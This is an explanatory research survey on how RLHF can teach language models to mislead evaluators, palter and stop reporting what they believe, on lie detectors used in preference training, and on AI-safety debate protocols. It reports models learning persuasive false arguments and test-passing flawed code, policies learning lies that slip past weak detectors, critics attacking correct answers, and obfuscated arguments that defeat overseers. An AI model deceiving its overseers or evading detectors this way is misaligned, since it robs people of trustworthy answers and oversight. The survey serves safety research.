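Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. Evaluators did not put in less effort either. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

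Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and some switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. Its faulty programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

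Wen and colleagues also trained a model with correctness itself as the reward. That model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The same kind of reinforcement learning worked well with a better reward, so the problem in the main experiment was the reward. More time or expertise might also have protected the evaluators, but the study did not test this.

### Claims that no longer follow beliefs

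Wen and colleagues' results don't show whether the trained model knew its answers were wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines this directly. Its title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without regard for the truth.

Their main test is a simulated shop. A user wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices, and an assistant has some or all of the product details. Liang and colleagues controlled what the assistant was told about the cheapest product. The feature could be present, absent or missing from the information. They then compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

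| What the assistant was told | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the model admitted this 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards.

To find out whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, p. They compared this with what it told the user, y, which is 1 if it claimed the statement was true and 0 if it claimed it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

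BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is near 0 for an honest model, whose claims follow its beliefs, and also for a model that always states the opposite of what it believes. An index near 1 means that beliefs have almost no bearing on claims. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that this was more because the model stopped reporting the truth than because it lost track of it. In the MASK benchmark's terms, RLHF damaged honesty more than accuracy.

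Paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, became much more common in the shop after RLHF. For example, someone might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its risks. Before RLHF, paltering and unverified claims lowered the quality of users' purchases by similar amounts. Afterwards, paltering was clearly more harmful than unverified claims, and its estimated effect was almost twice as large as before.

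The shop is close to a worst case, because the reward was immediate satisfaction and the user could check almost nothing. On two other benchmarks, one covering political questions and the other advice from 100 kinds of assistant, the four forms of bullshit that Liang and colleagues measured increased by about 4 to 10 percentage points. A language model identified these forms, and people given the same task often disagreed with one another, so the smaller increases are less certain than the results in the table.

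RLHF can also make a model's probabilities less informative. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was much worse after post-training. The RLHF objective may be one reason. Suppose a model is unsure and gives each of two answers half the time. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 is enough to make it give the higher-reward answer 98% of the time, even though it has learned nothing new about which is right. How often the model gives an answer then reflects the reward more than the model's uncertainty.

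### Where RLHF has helped

RLHF has also made models more truthful. In the results OpenAI published when it announced InstructGPT in 2022, GPT-3 scored 22% on TruthfulQA and a version of it trained only to imitate written answers scored 21%. InstructGPT, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 41%, so the improvement came with the reinforcement learning. On tasks where the answer had to stick to information in the prompt, InstructGPT did much better than GPT-3 but worse than the imitation-only version. GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time, InstructGPT 17% and the imitation-only version 8%.

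A plausible explanation for the TruthfulQA result is that raters often recognise popular misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, because their reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where raters struggle to tell which answer is true, so their results are best read as evidence about such tasks.

### Rewarding truth more directly

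Developers can change the reward to favour truth, for example by training on the kind of score that Wei and colleagues suggested for SimpleQA. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining scores zero. A policy with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses one point and 75% if it loses three. This removes the incentive to bluff, but it needs an answer key or a reliable checker. It may also fail to carry over to new questions, as it did in Yue's experiments with small models. Models can also game rewards for supported claims, as happened with FactGRPO.

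Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the rest of the policy as little as possible. They have not trained a model this way. The method needs a detector that recognises even implied agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

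A third approach gives raters better information. Researchers can train a lie detector on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, using examples labelled truthful or deceptive. While people label preferences, the detector flags suspicious answers for an expensive, trusted labeller to review. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this idea on about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In one pair, a chief financial officer asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the deceptive answer hides a recorded failure.

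The simulated labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, but rarely chose a detected one, so a policy could do best by lying without being caught. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced policies that deceived more than 85% of the time. When it caught 95%, only 8% of the trained policy's answers were lies.

The divergence penalty also made a large difference. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty kept the policy honest by keeping it close to the starting model, which was honest. When Cundy and Gleave reduced the penalty's coefficient, β, below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. DPO kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. It learns from a fixed set of answers, so the policy has fewer chances to find lies that get past the detector.

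*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to much larger models. With detectors that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Larger models seem to separate honest from deceptive answers more cleanly in their activations. In this setting, rejecting every flagged answer worked about as well as using the expensive labeller, as long as the detector rarely flagged honest answers.

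That condition is hard to meet outside the laboratory, where the detector's training data may not match the answers it checks. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama, while detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen, another model family, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. The detectors trained on other datasets still kept undetected deception as low as the original did, but reviewing so many honest answers would cancel most of the savings.

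Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog that earlier tests of lie detectors gave discouraging results, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, for example by paltering. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that was almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their RLHF-trained model. Even a perfect lie detector would miss an honest mistake about the two drugs, because catching it takes knowledge about the drugs, from the rater or from someone who can point out the problem.

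### Why a released model is weak evidence about RLHF

Laboratories have reported large drops in factual errors, but these cannot be credited to RLHF alone. Production post-training in 2026 mixes human preferences with RLAIF and RLVR, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe RLHF-style training as a shrinking share of the total as RLVR grows. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, but both the model and its training had changed, and the test allowed web search.

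The same caution applies to a released model that flatters its users or invents sources. Wen et al. and Liang et al. compared checkpoints from before and after a single stage of training, which is more informative. Their RLHF experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is uncertain.

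## How debate training works, step by step

Debate training updates the policy much as RLHF does, but the judge reads an argument against each answer before deciding that answer's reward. Researchers have tried several sets of debate rules. The rules Kenton and colleagues used to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems are a good starting point because they let the policy choose its own answers.

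### One training step

The step begins with a question. The policy, as proposer, reasons about it in private and then writes a visible answer that shows its working. It is warned that an opponent will look for any error, and that the judge may be less capable than the proposer and will rely on the proposer's explanation. The same policy then receives a critic's instructions, along with the question and the visible answer. It again reasons in private, then writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In some runs the proposer adds a rebuttal.

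In one problem, the task was to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer's answer was about 15.86. The proposer had found the lowest value of an intermediate quantity that met one necessary condition, without checking whether any three positive numbers produce that value. The critic pointed out that none do. The judge correctly ruled for the critic, since the true minimum is about 15.97.

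The judge sees only the visible text and decides whether the proposer's original final answer is correct. Its instructions tell it to ignore persuasive language and warn that the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions. The judge gives eight separate verdicts. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

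The two rewards always add up to 1, so one player can gain only what the other loses. Irving and colleagues described a zero-sum game rather than this constant-sum one, but subtracting one half from each reward makes the sum zero without changing either player's incentives. Kenton and colleagues also apply penalties outside this sum, for example when a critique exceeds the word limit.

A reward of 0.75 is informative mainly in comparison with the rewards for other attempts. The training program therefore picks one turn at random, plays the turns before it once, and samples several versions of the chosen turn. It continues the debate from each version to a verdict, then updates the policy on the chosen turn alone. Kenton and colleagues use a proprietary update algorithm, so the pseudocode below ends with a common public one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as described in *Rate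 or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026).

```
for each training question:
    turn   = random choice from {answer, critique, rebuttal}
    prefix = the turns before it, each played once by the policy

    for i = 1 to G:
        move[i]   = policy's version of this turn, given question and prefix
        debate    = prefix + move[i] + any later turns, each played once
        r         = share of 8 judge verdicts that accept the answer
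        reward[i] = (1 - r if turn is critique, else r) - penalties

    for i = 1 to G:
        advantage[i] = (reward[i] - mean(reward)) / (sd(reward) + tiny constant)

    update policy: raise the probability of moves with positive advantage,
                   lower the probability of moves with negative advantage
```

Suppose the program samples four answers to the drug question and they earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. If all four had earned 0.75, every advantage would be zero and the question would contribute nothing to the update.

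When the chosen turn is the critique, the program keeps the answer fixed and compares several critiques of it. The update favours whichever critique took the most votes away from the answer, even if the answer was correct. The same process can therefore teach the critic both to find real errors and to discredit correct answers.

Users normally see only the proposal, so better critiques and verdicts help them only if they have changed what the proposer says. Irving and colleagues also planned for this, letting the game stop after the opening answers when no reward is needed.

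### When the true answer earns more

Suppose the policy sometimes correctly answers "dangerous" to the drug question and sometimes gives a polished version of the false answer, "safe". In this invented example, the judge alone accepts the true answer 70% of the time and the false one 75% of the time, so the false answer gets a higher average reward. RLHF would push the policy the same way if its raters made the same errors as the judge.

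A critic that can explain the interaction is then added, and it attacks both answers. Acceptance of the true answer falls to 65%. Acceptance of the false answer falls to 35%, because the critic has a real flaw to describe. The model is now rewarded more often for giving the true answer.

The table adds two cases. Its last two columns assume that the policy writes one answer of each kind and that the judge gives one independent verdict on each.

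| | Judge accepts true answer | Judge accepts false answer | Only the true answer earns a reward | Only the false answer earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 75% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Critic that exposes real flaws | 65% | 35% | 42.3% | 12.3% |
| Critic that discredits everything | 20% | 15% | 17.0% | 12.0% |
| Equal acceptance rates | 50% | 50% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

When the critic discredits every answer, the judge rejects four out of five true answers. True answers still earn slightly more reward on average, because the judge rejects false answers even more often. But the judge gives both answers the same verdict in 71% of pairs, and the policy learns nothing from those. If the judge accepted true and false answers at equal rates, the pairs where only the true answer is accepted would cancel out those where only the false one is, and training would not systematically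 favor the truth.

Let T be the acceptance rate for true answers, F the rate for false ones, and q the probability that the policy gives the true answer. Its average reward is

qT + (1 − q)F

This rises with q only if T is greater than F, meaning that the true answer survives its strongest critique more often than the false answer survives its own. If half the answers are true, the judge's accuracy is ½ + (T − F)/2, which is 47.5% for the judge alone, 65% with the useful critic and 52.5% with the critic that discredits everything.

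Rad and colleagues reach the same condition for GRPO with a checker that makes mistakes. They call the gap J, so J = T − F, and in their simplest model the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out when J is positive, though more slowly if J is small, and take over when J is negative. Starting from equal numbers of true and false answers, J/σ is 0.60 with the useful critic and 0.13 with the critic that discredits everything, so learning begins about a fifth as fast with the second critic. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards for a small model learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

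Their experiment had no critic, and the error rates stayed where the researchers set them. In a debate, T and F change as both players learn. The average for false answers can also hide one that survives more often than the truth. If most false answers survive 35% of the time but one carefully worded version survives 70%, that version earns more reward than the truth at 65%, and training will favour it once the policy samples it. The policy also has to give the true answer occasionally, because an update can only strengthen answers the policy has sampled.

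There is some evidence that real critics can help judges tell correct answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems, without training any of them. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often when a critic was added, and rejected correct answers about as often as before. Researchers use proofs about optimal play to study the separate question of whether honesty would remain the best strategy against a much stronger opponent.

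### Which answers the players defend

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* assigned each debater one of two possible answers to a reading question, and half the time that answer was wrong. This kind of experiment can show whether true answers are easier to defend, but not whether a model would choose them more often.

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, the players choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one, because the researchers wanted to avoid explicitly training a model to deceive. In their experiments, however, they assigned sides, reasoning that if an honest player beats every liar, a player free to choose would learn to be honest.

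Making the liar commit to an answer at the start can also help the honest player. "AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which two players revealed a total of six pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the game.

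In the 2018 game, two players each propose an answer and the judge picks a winner. This suits questions about what is best. In the paper's example, one player recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. "Alaska" is hard to fault until someone offers a better destination. The first player can then object that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The players argue about this single point and don't discuss beaches or weather.

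When only one player proposes an answer, as in Kenton and colleagues' version, the judge only has to decide whether that answer is right. The verdict is then easy to compare with the ground truth, and the critic has a reason to look for something to dispute. If each player had to propose an answer, two copies of the same model would often agree on a mathematics problem and have little to argue about.

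### Who has the last word

The critic has an advantage because it sees the answer before writing and can tailor its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every attack in advance. Kenton and colleagues consider some of this advantage useful because it forces the proposer to write a convincing solution from the start. Allowing the proposer a rebuttal shifts the advantage to the proposer, which can then make claims that go unchallenged.

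Simultaneous turns remove the difference in information between the players. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the proposer gives its answer first, then both players write their speeches for each turn without seeing each other's. Irving and colleagues also considered holding two debates on each question with the order reversed, which would double the judge's reading. They also suggested borrowing from the board game Go, where the second player receives extra points to offset the first player's advantage.

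None of these changes stops a player from saving its best argument for its final turn. American school and college debating forbids new arguments in the closing speeches, and the LessWrong post *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety* recommends copying that rule. A commenter on the post suggests letting either player give up part of its reward for another round, so that a proposer could answer an outrageous final claim. Neither the post nor its comments include experiments on these ideas.

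Longer debates also use more compute, and their benefit is uncertain. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. But they didn't train a model, and rebuttals could still affect what players learn, because a critic has less to gain from an easily refuted objection when the proposer can reply.

### What the critic may say

The critic's reward of 1 − r, which it earned only for disagreeing, overrode Kenton and colleagues' instructions to be honest. Their main instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. Another version told it to make the strongest possible case against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both sets of instructions had produced the same adversarial behaviour.

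Elasky and colleagues' critic commits to agreeing or disagreeing before the speeches begin, and both players can win. A trainer could reward such a critic whenever the verdict matches its stance, so that it would lose nothing by endorsing a true answer. But Irving and colleagues warn that if both players can earn a reward by appearing honest, they may collude and learn to tell the judge consistent lies. A constant-sum reward prevents this, because a critic that helps a false answer through gives up its own reward, but it also leads the critic to attack every answer, even a true one.

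Limiting length is a cruder control. In early runs without a limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long replies. The 150-word limit applies only to the visible critique, so the critic can still reason at length in private. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

### The judge and the weights

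Kenton and colleagues froze the judge, which was a smaller model than the policy. Irving and colleagues also kept their judge fixed, explaining that training it alongside the players would assume someone already knew the truth during the debate. The drawback is that a frozen judge's weaknesses don't change, so the players have time to find them.

A human judge would be too slow to settle every debate, so Irving and colleagues propose training a reward model to predict people's verdicts. This is much like RLHF, except that the model's input would be a whole debate. They expect judging a debate to be easier than taking part in one, so the reward model could be less capable than the debaters and need less data. People could check its verdicts by judging some of the same debates.

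Averaging eight verdicts makes the reward less random, but it does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Panels of different judges might correct it, though Carro and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested them in debates. Averaging also rewards arguments that win only a few verdicts. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles rarely won a majority, so most would have earned nothing under a majority rule, but they sometimes won a few verdicts, and each one added to the critic's reward.

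Using one set of weights for both players keeps them roughly equal in strength. Irving and colleagues consider this important because a proposer much stronger than its critic could tell lies the critic cannot refute. Separate weights would double the memory needed but stop the two roles from interfering with each other's learning. Freezing the critic is simpler than either option, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, training with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic, which suggests that the critic has to improve along with the proposer.

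When both players improve together, the reward is a poor measure of progress because each player's gains can cancel the other's. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both players learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to the first player that starts lying again. To check for such cycles, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Proposers improved for roughly the first 40% of training and critics for roughly the first quarter, and the researchers saw no clear cycles after that.

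## When telling the truth is the winning strategy

The case for debate training is an argument about incentives, and it has four premises:

1. In a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie.
2. Once a debate has narrowed to one small dispute, the judge settles it correctly.
3. Training brings both players close to their best possible play.
4. A policy that learns to answer truthfully under attack also answers truthfully when no critic is present.

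Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine whether the first premise holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that the game's *Nash equilibria* are honest. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an honest equilibrium, both players would tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The argument fails if any premise is false. In the drug example, the critic might not find the interaction, or the judge might not believe it. The policy might never produce the answer "dangerous" during training, or might learn to give it only when it predicts an attack. Most of the theory concerns the first premise and assumes the second.

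### What the 2018 theorem proves

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with H, a simple program that reads a debate and outputs yes or no. H runs in *polynomial time*, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. They then worked out which questions H could decide with help from debaters who have unlimited computing power.

| Moves before the judge decides | The answer is "yes" if | Problems covered | Training method in the analogy |
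|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Imitation |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning with one player |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-move games |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Debate |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". With one move, a single player looks for an answer x that H accepts. This covers NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. RLHF belongs in this row because it needs a rater who can recognise a good answer when shown one. With two moves, H must still accept x after every possible reply y.

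Each extra move can let debate solve more complex problems. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps.

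The theorem says that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. The proof is short because it uses the older result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula like the one in the last row. One debater, Alice, chooses the ∃ values and the other, Bob, chooses the ∀ values. If the formula is true, Alice has a choice each turn that keeps it true whatever Bob does, so H accepts at the end. If it is false, Bob always has a choice that keeps it false.

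This guarantees that honesty can win, but it doesn't make every player honest, because if Bob is bound to lose, he earns the same whatever he says. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE. They take it to mean that a weak judge need not limit what strong models can learn.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Counting prime numbers is an example of how a weak judge can cope. The judge can easily check whether one number is prime, but can't check every number in a large range. In a small version, suppose Alice claims that there are 12 primes from 0 to 31, when there are 11. In each round, she splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her previous claim. Bob then picks the half he disputes.

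| Alice's disputed claim | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 has 12 | 0–15: 6, 16–31: 6 | 6 and 5 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 has 6 | 16–23: 3, 24–31: 3 | 3 and 2 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 has 3 | 24–27: 1, 28–31: 2 | 0 and 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 has 1 | 24–25: 1, 26–27: 0 | 0 and 0 | 24–25 |
| 24–25 has 1 | 24: 0, 25: 1 | 0 and 0 | 25 |

After five rounds, Alice has committed to the claim that 25 is prime. The judge has checked five additions and now only needs to notice that 25 is 5 × 5. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts must add up, so at least one half is always wrong. If she had said 11 at the start, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. For the numbers up to about a billion, the same debate takes 30 rounds.

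Disputes about medicine don't divide so neatly, and they often end with a piece of evidence. The drug debate, for example, might depend on one line in a long study. Irving and colleagues would let the players reveal small parts of sources too long for the judge to read, as long as the players cannot fake them. They compare debating without such evidence to debating whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody ever shows the coin.

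### Obfuscated arguments

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he knows the true count for every half. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, which a real critic lacks. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest player could exploit a critic's limited computing power with an *obfuscated argument*. The player splits a false claim into so many plausible pieces that the opponent can be sure something is wrong without being able to say where.

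Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number has no divisors except 1 and itself, when it is the product of two huge primes. Bob can use quick tests to learn that the number isn't prime, but they don't reveal a divisor. Alice splits the possible divisors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about one of the ranges, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method could do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, the chance that his chosen range contains a divisor halves in every round. After roughly a thousand rounds, he will almost certainly be disputing a number that isn't a divisor, and he will lose.

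Alice doesn't need to know the divisors either, so the lie takes little work to tell and a great deal to refute, which is the reverse of the first premise. Here Bob could show the judge the quick test, if the rules let him start a new line of argument, but on a medical question he may have only a strong suspicion. The judge can't just accept "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest critic can say the same about a true argument.

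In forum comments, Irving says that most experiments since then have been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem. So the absence of obfuscated arguments from published trials is poor evidence that trained debaters would not use them. Theorists have responded to the problem by changing the rules of debate.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate in 2024. It assumes that the players can follow an explicit procedure for reaching the answer, some steps of which may rely on human judgement. The honest player must be able to carry out the whole procedure, but it can be far too long for the judge. The method is called doubly efficient because the players need only polynomial time and the judge does much less work than they do.

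Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out a version that allows for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. A record of the procedure is a string of bits, and Alice claims that the last bit will be 1, for "yes", with a probability of at least two-thirds. The players go through the record one bit at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
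2. Each player gets a random number from a fresh copy of the other. The two numbers together determine the bit, so neither player can choose it.
3. Bob lets the step stand or stops the debate and accuses Alice of misstating the probability.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge samples the disputed step many times and compares the average with Alice's figure. If Bob never stops it, the last bit is the verdict. The procedure prevents obfuscation because it fixes how the argument divides into steps. Bob can carry out each step himself, so he can find any step that Alice misstated.

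The proof also requires the procedure to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that small errors in the human judgements change the probability of a "yes" by at most K times as much. If Alice's claim is true, she can then win with a probability of at least two-thirds whatever Bob does. The number of samples the judge needs depends on K and not on the length of the procedure, but it can be very large. With K = 1, the formula gives about 20 million samples of one disputed step, so the result describes how the number of samples grows and isn't a practical method.

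The need for an explicit procedure is a more basic limit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers arguments that split each claim into q sub-claims and repeat this d times. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's part to a single question, but the players' work would still grow with q^d. With 99 sub-claims per claim and three levels, they would have to go through 970,299 sub-claims at the lowest level.

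### Prover–estimator debate

The same three theorists proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to avoid that exhaustive search. Alice, the prover, again breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and argues that his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

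In the divisor example, Alice could list many small ranges and claim that none contains a divisor. Bob can reply that each claim is very probably true. Not knowing where the divisors are no longer helps Alice, because it keeps her from showing that any of Bob's estimates is wrong.

But Bob's estimates would look almost the same if the number really were prime, so a tiny error in every estimate is enough to reverse the conclusion. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are *stable*, meaning small errors in the estimates do not change the answer. The divisor argument is not stable, because a single false sub-claim overturns it.

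Irving adds that Alice must know how to answer the sub-claims correctly. Otherwise, someone could rewrite a problem with so much redundancy that it looked stable, even though neither player could answer the rewritten pieces. The players also need similar abilities, which in practice means using the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't answer. Irving thinks this is avoidable if the two are similar and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. The training runs by Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles but kept the proposer's reasoning private.

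Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee is also weaker than earlier ones. It holds on average over a collection of questions, so players could remain dishonest on a small fraction of them. Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy, but the right reply can depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, so he might have to learn a new defence each time she changed her approach.

### A protocol that penalises fragile arguments

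Li and colleagues' own protocol gives a stronger guarantee for the same stable arguments. Suppose Alice supports a statistical assumption by saying that most of the relevant published papers, 66 out of 99, are correct and endorse it. If the assumption is unsupported, at most 49 papers can be correct and endorse it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which ones, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of finding a false claim.

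If Alice had said that only 50 papers endorse the assumption, one false claim among them would overturn her conclusion. Bob would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too fragile, and she loses immediately.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with *fractional block sensitivity* (ρ). Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of changes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 endorsements, each needs a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. For an argument in which all n sub-claims must be true, ρ is n.

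Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits the disputed claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must imply her original claim.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

After d rounds, the judge decides the one small claim that remains. If Alice's original answer was wrong, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to another wrong answer, so she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, that is 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. In this example, 191 repetitions give the judge at least a 95% chance of rejecting a wrong answer, and the judge decides at most one small claim in each. If every claim had 99 sub-claims,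 the full argument would contain 970,299 of these small claims.

The protocol assumes that an honest Alice can find an argument that is robust at every level and can answer every sub-claim, and that people can check whether correct answers to the sub-claims would settle the claim above them. Under these assumptions, honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both players, meaning that each does best by being honest whatever the other does. The guarantee covers each individual question, so dishonesty isn't the better strategy on even a small fraction of them.

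Debate still can't reliably settle the divisor claim. If Alice halves the range in each round, ρ is only 2, but over a thousand rounds Bob's chance of finding the error falls to 1 in 2^1000. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can avoid this kind of problem if the players can learn the judge's opinions only by asking for them. If ρ is 4 at each of three levels, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 questions, even with an honest Bob helping the judge. They conclude that further progress will require letting the players learn the judge's opinions in some other way. It is hard to see how, since the equivalent of the trick used in mathematics would be to read the code that produces a person's judgements.

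### When the judge is wrong about the last step

These theorems define the correct answer as the one that follows from the judge's verdicts on the smallest claims. If judges share a mistaken belief, perfect play leads to the answer that the mistake implies. For example, if every judge believes that widely prescribed drugs are safe in any combination, the drug debate can narrow to the right point and still end in the wrong verdict.

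Irving explains the problem by imagining a judge with unlimited time who explores every branch of an argument, not just the one the players choose. Debate is a shortcut to that judge's conclusion. The protocols address the risk that debate reaches a different conclusion. But even the judge's conclusion could be bad, because people are systematically biased. Debate rules can correct some kinds of bias, but he regards the rest as a major unsolved problem. His example is AI safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new scheme will work.

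### Whether people favour the truth when nobody objects

Only experiments on human judges can show whether they satisfy the first two premises. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

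| Model | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

With both versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie, the difference between the two sides could have been due to chance. The newer models gave no consistent advantage to the truth either. A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, so belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

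In the first two experiments, participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. A reward based on those ratings would have favoured the misleading model. But in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, the models that argued against the theories got better ratings, so the result from the first two experiments is less certain than the changes in belief.

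Some results favoured the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, participants also drafted social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would publicly post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. With each of the newer models, arguing for it raised that share by less than 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about claims they have to defend in public. A judge might take similar care over a verdict, but participants in these experiments did not give verdicts.

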